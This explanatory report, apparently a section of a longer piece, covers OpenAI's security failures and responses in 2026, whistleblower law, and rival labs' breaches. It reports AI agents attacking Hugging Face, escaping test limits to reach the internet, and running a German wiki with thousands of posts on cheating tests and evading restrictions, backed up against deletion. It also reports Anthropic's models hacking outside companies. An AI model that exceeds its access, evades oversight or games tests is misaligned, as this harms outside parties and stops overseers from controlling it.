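In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman says he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, which is very simple, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Many were probably harmless alone, but an attacker might have combined them.

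The results of the sprint are encouraging but hard to interpret. Agents reproduced 19.5% of suspected flaws. The rest may have been false alarms, or OpenAI may have been unable to recreate the right conditions. OpenAI puts the false-positive rate after this check at 0.81%, so its engineers spent little time on false alarms. It withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes.

Teams also closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before they had finished listing the company's systems. OpenAI was gathering existing findings into a shared backlog at the time, so staff had probably known about many of these issues before the sprint and left them unfixed. OpenAI also found that some fixes engineers had approved were not yet running everywhere, so some closed issues were not fully repaired.

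OpenAI has not published the total number of flaws, how serious they were or how many remain. The sprint was better suited to finding faulty software than excessive access. If a thousand engineers can read a sensitive project because someone gave them permission, the software is working correctly, so an agent looking for bugs may not flag their access. Brockman says OpenAI uses its models to look for accounts with too many privileges, but he gives no figures.

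### The Cathedral sprint and other outside tests

On 2 November 2026, a day before the Reuters article, OpenAI announced it was preparing another sprint. It said researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems would work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences and find weaknesses. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said they would also test fixes. OpenAI described the scope only as its systems and platforms, which could include anything from ChatGPT's login page to the monorepo.

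Outsiders may notice weaknesses that employees have grown used to, and they have less to lose by reporting them. But Cathedral is OpenAI's partner, and the public will learn only what the two companies choose to release. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing lessons from the Defense Factory, with practical guidance for other companies. This is useful, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its findings. EconoTimes' report on the new sprint gives no start date and mentions no plan to publish the results.

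OpenAI may have timed the announcement to answer the Reuters article. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so OpenAI probably knew the article was coming. It is unlikely to have arranged a partnership with an outside firm in a few days, but it could easily have chosen when to announce one. The announcement gave no start date, so it did not have to come out that week.

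OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT or Codex can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000 before bonuses, but new bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. OpenAI promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron had received its $6,500 on 1 September, about a month too early to qualify.

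On 6 November, OpenAI announced that it and Hacktron would test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron's researchers had exploited that kind of weakness when they got in through a forum that another company hosted.

The closest thing to an independent check began later that month. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work on site, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They could find out whether the new monitoring works, but their task doesn't seem to include checking who can read the source code or enter a conference room.

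### Complaints and measures compared

| Complaint | Measure | Date | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people can read the code | Separate repositories for much of the most sensitive work | Unknown | Mixed: Hacktron reached the monorepo in July 2026, and its contents are disputed |
| Research documents are too widely available | Tenting and restricted access | From 2024 | One of Reuters' five sources confirms the restrictions; no published test |
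| Nobody regularly reviews internal tools | Regular reviews | By November 2026 | OpenAI's word only |
| An employee allegedly bugged a room he had no right to enter | Fingerprint scans at sensitive labs; security sweeps | Scans by July 2025; sweeps by September 2026 | A sweep found the recorder; no known change to the room's access |
| OpenAI does not properly monitor tests of new models | Monitoring of all tests with tools for the most capable models | August 2026 | A model reportedly reached the internet in September; outside assessment began in November |
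| OpenAI dismisses outsiders' reports of flaws | Higher rewards | November 2026 | Too early to judge; no published response times |

The row about the bugged room differs from the others because nobody has reported that staff complained about doors before someone hid the recorder.

The biggest gap is in the first row. The most specific complaint is about source code. OpenAI has published figures on bugs, fixes and monitoring, but not on how many people can read the monorepo today or how many could in 2022. It could publish those numbers without helping an attacker much.

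### A working programme or a series of reactions?

Some of the dates support Widmann's claim that OpenAI's security programme was working. The board created the committee and appointed Nakasone before the public learned of the 2023 break-in, and OpenAI was already separating internal information before DeepSeek released its model. The sweep that found the recorder was routine. OpenAI's two stated reasons for its restrictions in August 2026 were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and no outsider had forced it to consider that evidence.

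However, OpenAI made its largest changes after incidents. It learned in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and within about a month it had paused training, extended its monitoring and, according to Reuters' source, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers. The technology needed for these steps was already available in June. In 2025, OpenAI had written about building a system to monitor and control its agents in real time. That plan may have been meant mainly for products such as Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, but it shows that the company understood the risk.

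Tightening security after an incident does not prove a company was negligent, because it may have learned something it could not have known before. The criticism is fair if someone had already pointed out the problem and a remedy was available. Both were true of monitoring. The case is less clear for the forum login, because the Codex flaw of March 2026 was only a general warning. It is weakest for the recorder, because no earlier warning about the room is known and OpenAI's own staff found the device.

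OpenAI had a security programme from 2024 onward that went beyond public relations. But until the summer of 2026 it apparently lacked either the engineers or the authority to slow down research, and that changed only because of an attack on another company.

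## What happens to employees who raise concerns

An OpenAI employee who notices a security problem can tell a manager, use an anonymous hotline, write to the board, go to a regulator or talk to a journalist. The risks of each route affect how much outsiders hear, and may help explain why Reuters' five sources would not give their names.

### Five routes

A manager is usually the best person to tell first, because managers can often have unneeded access removed the same day. But the fix may delay the manager's own project. In 2026, two employees emailed executives about the monitoring of tests, and the executives answered by citing the release schedule.

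OpenAI said in June 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline suits someone reporting a widespread problem, such as colleagues sharing passwords. It offers less protection if only four people know about a flaw, because the description alone narrows down who reported it.

The board can overrule management. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and the concessions they obtained included rules on directors' duties. According to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026), directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In principle, a director should not reject tighter limits on access to code because they would delay a profitable launch. But an employee still has to reach a director, and Aschenbrenner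 says he received a warning for doing that.

A regulator can look at confidential evidence without publishing it. US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity may not cover an employee who reports that too many engineers can read a folder, because that usually breaks no law.

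Talking to the press is the riskiest way to raise a security concern, because the evidence may be secret. An engineer who wants to prove that OpenAI's code is too easy to access might need to show a list of projects or a page of permission settings, which could tell an attacker where to look. If she leaves these out, readers have only her word. The immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover telling journalists, so OpenAI could dismiss or sue her for sharing the evidence, even if it proves her claim.

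### The exit agreements and the open letter of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. That month, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that the company asked departing staff to sign agreements barring them from ever criticising it or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days the company dropped the ban and released most former employees from it.

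On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed, though they accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

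OpenAI's reply mentioned the hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, Axios reported. Neither was the independent organisation the signatories had wanted. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that OpenAI was the only company in the institute's AI Safety Index to have published a full whistleblowing policy.

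### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said it had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

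The three gave their side a week later, in posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Each described a different reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
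- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak and colleagues write that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

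OpenAI says these accounts are incomplete. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

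OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the matter. It may have good reasons, since describing a leak can reveal what leaked, and companies rarely discuss individual dismissals. But Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, which these reasons don't explain. The rules may also have been unclear, since Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on.

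Some evidence favours the company. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the outside assessors OpenAI announced in November. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised it. OpenAI evidently did not dismiss everyone who publicly supported slowing development.

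Nobody has reported that any of the three dismissed employees had complained about access to code or documents, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who do. The dismissals could still discourage such complaints, because an employee almost always has to handle sensitive information to make a security complaint, and OpenAI said it dismissed all three for mishandling such information. OpenAI also said it dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for suspected leaking.

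Reuters' sources wanted OpenAI to guard its information more strictly, which would require punishing people who break the rules. But stricter rules also make it easier to find one that a critic has broken. Clear written rules and written reasons for a dismissal would help employees tell whether someone was fired for breaking a rule or for raising concerns.

Wang's account also bears on the staff warnings. If it is accurate, OpenAI clearly violated the principle of least privilege by leaving her with access to an executive's inbox after she had asked for it to be removed, and then dismissed her for using that access by mistake, although she had reported both the mistake and the access.

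### The agents on the German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* reports that the agents wrote about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, sharing ways to cheat on tests and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

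OpenAI did not disclose this. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety non-profit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They shared their findings with Reuters, which published them on 4 September. Six days later, Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported further sites that researchers had found.

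Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that unnamed employees had told Reuters that OpenAI executives pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) attributed a milder claim to two people familiar with the matter, that officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Officials can keep an incident secret without threatening anyone. Reuters also cited four people who said some investigators wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity, but others, including legal advisers, resisted.

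OpenAI's spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and Nolan reports that the company later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. As reported, neither denial covers executives who were not lawyers. There is strong evidence that OpenAI chose not to tell the public, because it confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. The claim that executives pressed employees to stay silent is much less certain.

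OpenAI defended its silence by saying that the AI industry had no standard for reporting cases in which models behave in unintended ways, and it promised a framework within weeks. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but did not say when.

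The argument is weaker as an answer to Congress. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, a question it could have answered without an industry standard. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

The press could report this case in detail because the agents had left their messages on a public website. Von Arx and Slade Byrd could examine them without an employee handing over any documents. Someone worried about who can read OpenAI's code has no such public evidence.

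### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for making certain reports, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. Three conditions limit this protection.

The law covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result. The law therefore excludes most product engineers and office staff, and it also excludes former employees and contractors.

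The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself, for example by not following the safety framework it has to publish. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

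Finally, SB 53 protects employees only if they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, one of their managers, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak probably had a job that the law covers, but it would not have protected his conversations with METR.

The law also requires large developers such as OpenAI to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must send monthly updates to whoever made a report and inform its officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. If this requirement had existed in 2022, OpenAI would have had a dated record of any warnings that qualified. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would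 have dismissed the employee anyway.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job. It protects those who report to the government or a manager, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but it appears not to have become law by early December 2026. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if the lapse breaks no law.

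### An engineer who reports that too many people can read the code

Suppose an engineer who works on ChatGPT's payment page finds that 2,000 colleagues can read a folder of training code that only 50 of them need. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and three months later OpenAI fires her.

SB 53 probably does not cover her, because her job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. A security engineer whose work includes protecting the weights would be more likely to meet that condition, but would still have to connect the folder to a catastrophic risk. A thief would have to turn the code into a dangerous model, and someone would then have to cause a disaster with it. A court might well find that too remote to be a "specific and substantial danger".

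A breach of OpenAI's published framework would be easier to show. SB 53 requires OpenAI to explain in that framework how it protects unreleased weights. If OpenAI had also promised there to restrict access to training code, the security engineer could report that it was breaking that promise, but this argument would fail if the framework covered only weights.

The older law would help the payment engineer only if leaving the folder open broke another law. It might if the folder contained customers' personal data, or if OpenAI had told investors that it strictly limited access to its code.

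| Report | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment engineer tells her manager about the folder | Probably not covered | Covered only if she reasonably believes it breaks a law | Probably covered |
| A security engineer tells the attorney general that OpenAI is breaking its framework's rules on weights | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
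| Either engineer gives the details to a reporter | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 better protects employees who warn about what a model might do than those who warn about theft from the company. A safety team employee who warned that nobody was watching models during hacking tests could point directly to the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack, although the damage would still have to be large enough for the law to apply. Most of the complaints Reuters reported were about access to code and documents, and the employees who made them would have had little protection even under the law as it stands in 2026.

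## Security failures at Google, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's rivals have had many of the same kinds of failure. An engineer at Google copied confidential files for almost a year. Anthropic published source code by mistake and let outsiders use a model it considered too dangerous to release. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an employee left a working access key on the internet for about two months. It is hard to say whether OpenAI is more careless than these companies.

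| Case | What was exposed | Access used | Time before the company noticed or acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Designs for AI chips and data centres | His own, which he needed for his job | 19 months | Prison sentence of just under a year |
| Anthropic: Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of a coding tool | None; Anthropic published it | Hours | Copies spread online |
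| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, but not its weights | A supplier's systems | Up to two weeks | Anthropic investigated |
| xAI: leaked key, 2025 | Use of unreleased models | A key in public code | About two months | The code came down |
| xAI: Xuechen Li, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files about xAI's models | His own | 17 days | Two lawsuits |

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

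Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently. According to the first indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he copied material from confidential files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Copying the material into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection.

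The first indictment covered more than 500 files. A second, in February 2025, covered more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice, and the trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but none of the trade secrets in the charges were model weights.

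According to the indictment, Google let employees open these secrets only if their work required it, logged transfers to services such as Dropbox, and had analysts look for suspicious patterns. Prosecutors had a reason to describe these defences favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it. But if the description is accurate, Google already had much of what OpenAI's staff reportedly wanted. Least privilege reduces the number of possible thieves, but it can't stop someone whose job requires the files, as Ding's did.

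### How Google caught him

Google noticed Ding only when he uploaded more files, to a second personal account, on 2 December 2023. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files, and Google did not find them.

Meanwhile Ding had founded an AI start-up in China and pitched it to investors in Beijing. Google's security officials received a tip on 29 December, The Wire China reports. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

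Ding copied the stolen files to his own computer during the three weeks between the interview and the search. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he did so less than two weeks before he resigned, after signing the statement. Google already had the records that would have exposed him. If someone had searched them on 8 December, the company could have called the FBI before he made that copy.

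### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury took only three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand.

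On the espionage counts, Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the main uploads. The ruling shows how difficult it could be to prove an espionage charge against Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, because evidence that he hoped to work in Saudi Arabia would not be enough.

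On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That article gives the fine as $25,000, but Amy Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

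It is unclear how much Google lost. Prosecutors said Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, his lawyer told the jury that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is accurate for the December 2023 uploads but overstates Google's detection of the earlier ones.

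Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description may have helped Ding, but it reflects badly on Google. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for 19 months, a trained spy who stopped in May 2023 and didn't pitch a start-up in public might never have been caught.

### Anthropic's leaked code and restricted model

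On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that included a source map by mistake. A source map links the compressed code that customers receive to the readable original, which helps programmers trace bugs. This one let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of Anthropic's code. People outside the company noticed within hours and made copies. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

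Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* probably overstates the damage when it argues that competitors can now replicate years of engineering decisions about how Claude Code manages information and coordinates tools. Customers already had the compressed program, which a determined rival could have studied, and the leak did not include Claude's weights. OpenAI publishes the code of its own command-line coding tool. The mistake is still embarrassing, because an automatic check for source maps is easy to add to a release process.

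The second incident involved a more dangerous product, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding software flaws for a general release, so in April 2026 it shared it with a small group that included Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Unauthorised users gained access the same day, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Patricia Miller, 2026). Bloomberg revealed the access two weeks later and reported that the users had gone through a supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the users had reached its own systems.

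These users could query the model but not copy it, so Anthropic was able to cut off their access, which it could not have done with stolen weights. But the restriction, the main safeguard against misuse of the model's hacking skills, failed on its first day. Hacktron's researchers also got into OpenAI through a system that another company ran.

Anthropic acknowledged three cases, similar to the Hugging Face attack, in which its models hacked outside companies, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. Anthropic attributed them to Irregular, a contractor that helps run tests and had wrongly left the models with internet access. Irregular said it had resolved the problem and was developing new standards for safe testing. Anthropic was still responsible for what its models could access, even if the contractor made the mistake.

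### What Anthropic's security standard excludes

Anthropic has published a standard called ASL-3 for protecting its model weights, and first applied it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under the standard, Anthropic promises to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The company said it had put more than 100 measures in place, among them limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights.

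The standard does not cover theft by states that specifically target Anthropic or by "sophisticated insiders". Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered employees with access to systems that process the weights. It therefore resembles RAND's third level without the protection against the insiders best placed to steal, and it would not cover theft by someone in Ding's position.

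ASL-3 also covers only model weights. Neither the Claude Code leak nor the access to Mythos Preview would breach it, and an Anthropic employee worried about research notes in the company chat could not cite it. Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down what it does not promise, since this lets outsiders hold it to what it does promise. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy that contains the standard, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

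### The leaked key and the lawsuits at xAI

In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key to the company's models in public code on GitHub. The key gave access to unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, including some that appeared to be made for Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such leaks, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security team, which told it to report the leak through the bug bounty programme. The code was removed from GitHub a few hours later.

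xAI's response resembles the complaints that outside researchers have made about OpenAI. In both cases someone offered a company useful information for nothing and had trouble getting it to the right person.

The allegations against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok, are more serious but less certain. In a suit filed in August 2025, xAI accused him of copying confidential files to a personal system on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, and of deleting records to hide it. The company said it discovered this on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether he had stolen anything.

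In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing harassment" and said it had no interest in other labs' trade secrets. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had not described any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Judge Lin dismissed it in February 2026, finding that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not shown that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or used what they took. She allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

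If xAI's account of Li is accurate, its monitoring worked much faster than Google's had but still did not stop him from taking the files. Companies have good reason to check the recent downloads of anyone who resigns. If xAI had done so before Li's last day, it might have caught him before he returned his company laptop.

### Why a count of incidents is misleading

These cases all became public for reasons that have little to do with how serious they were. The public knows about Ding because prosecutors charged him and about Li because xAI chose to sue. The Claude Code leak was public from the start. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI stayed secret for more than a year, and Google or Anthropic may have had a similar one that nobody has revealed.

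Good security can make a company look worse. Suppose one company suffers ten thefts, notices two and announces one, while another suffers three, and notices and announces all three. The second company would have three times as many publicly known thefts, although it had fewer thefts and is better at detecting them.

The total also depends on what counts as an incident. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many cases. Most may be trivial, but those that newspapers report are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

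The companies also differ in ways that affect the count. Google has far more employees than the other three, so it has more potential insider threats. OpenAI gets more attention from reporters, and perhaps from attackers.

OpenAI stands out for the number of employees who reportedly warned management beforehand. No failure at Google, Anthropic or xAI is known to have followed an internal warning that executives rejected. The difference could mean that OpenAI's managers were worse at listening, or that its employees were more willing to talk to journalists.

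### Independent assessments

The most direct comparison is the Financial Times report of December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same point on RAND's scale. This is some evidence that OpenAI's security was not much worse than Anthropic's by then. But two companies can get the same rating for different reasons, for example if one protects its weights well and its research notes badly, and the other does the reverse.

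The Future of Life Institute publishes the method behind its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. However, the grades cover safety in general, and none of the index's six categories is devoted to security. A company can also score well on documents without anyone testing its security.

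In November 2025, the security company Wiz searched GitHub for passwords and keys belonging to 50 leading private AI companies, including in deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects. It verified leaks at 65% of the companies, which suggests that the mistake at xAI was common. But Wiz did not rank the companies, Google was not among them, and a search of public code can't show who inside a company can read its secrets.

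A fair comparison would require giving the same testers the same number of days and the same starting access at each company, and recording how far they got and how long it took anyone to notice. OpenAI did poorly in Hacktron's test, but without the same test at Google, Anthropic and xAI, the result does not show that they would have done better.

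## The dispute over speed, secrecy and espionage

The arrest of October 2026 and the staff warnings reported in November revived an old argument about how much speed an AI company should give up for security. Some people think competition makes good security impossible. Others want the state to help protect the labs, and their critics worry about the harm so much secrecy would do.

### Reactions to the two reports

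Most published reactions were to the arrest. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers thought the arrest showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see. The questions Alfozan allegedly put to OpenAI's internal AI tool support that conclusion better than the recorder does.

Leavy (2026) noted in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* that the recorder was a $14 Chinese-made development board, a small circuit board that hobbyists program. OpenAI had called the device sophisticated. Both descriptions may be right, because clever software can run on cheap parts.

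Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, suggested that this might be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm. It is premature to call the case confirmed, because the charge is untested, and it would not be the first, because a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January of stealing Google's AI secrets.

Coverage after the Reuters report was mostly about the companies' response. Three weeks later, Constantin described OpenAI and Anthropic hiring from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state-backed espionage, said foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service recruits an engineer. They would be less help with the complaint about source code, because fixing that requires someone to go through the access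 lists and remove people.

### Does competition rule out good security?

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. According to AsiaOne, he added that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, even from America's greatest adversaries.

The incentives he describes are real. Suppose two American labs are one month apart and a set of security measures would slow either of them by 10%. If only the leader adopts the measures, it loses 1.2 months of progress over a year and falls into second place. Its customers and investors will notice the lost lead, but they may never learn of a theft that the measures prevented. Much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state would fall on people outside the company, so even a lab that calculates carefully will spend less on preventing it than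 the public would want.

DePue worked at OpenAI until a few months before the Hugging Face attack, and the executives' reply to the two employees who wanted better monitoring is the kind of decision he meant. But his post is an opinion about what leaders want, and "can't" may be too strong.

Anthropic has since given up some speed voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had also paused some of its training, in August, but only after its agents attacked another company.

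Anthropic may have given up little, since its smaller-scale research continues during the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, around 5 to 7% of its length.

This estimate can support either side. DePue could say that Anthropic paused only because the pause set it back so little. Someone who disagrees with him could reply that six weeks of security work caused little setback, so other labs have less excuse for not doing the same. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, because it covers when dangerous capabilities arrive, not the customers or revenue Anthropic might lose. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept to a longer delay while a competitor overtook it.

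DePue's claim also depends on the security measure. Strict compartments slow research, and OpenAI's staff found them awkward in 2025. Other fixes take little work. OpenAI took no more than a day to repair the login flaw that Hacktron used, and doing so a year earlier would not have delayed any product. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for leaving such flaws unfixed.

### Aschenbrenner's case for state-level protection

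Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest argument for much stronger security in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development, and he thought whoever had such systems first could gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that the labs were already developing the ideas needed to build them, so a foreign state that stole those ideas in 2024 or 2025 would benefit years later, and tightening security in 2027 would be too late.

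He thought the labs protected these ideas about as well as an ordinary start-up would. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, companies stored them on outside services that hackers could break into, and researchers talked about their work at parties. Two years later, Reuters reported very similar complaints about open access and research notes on GitHub and Slack.

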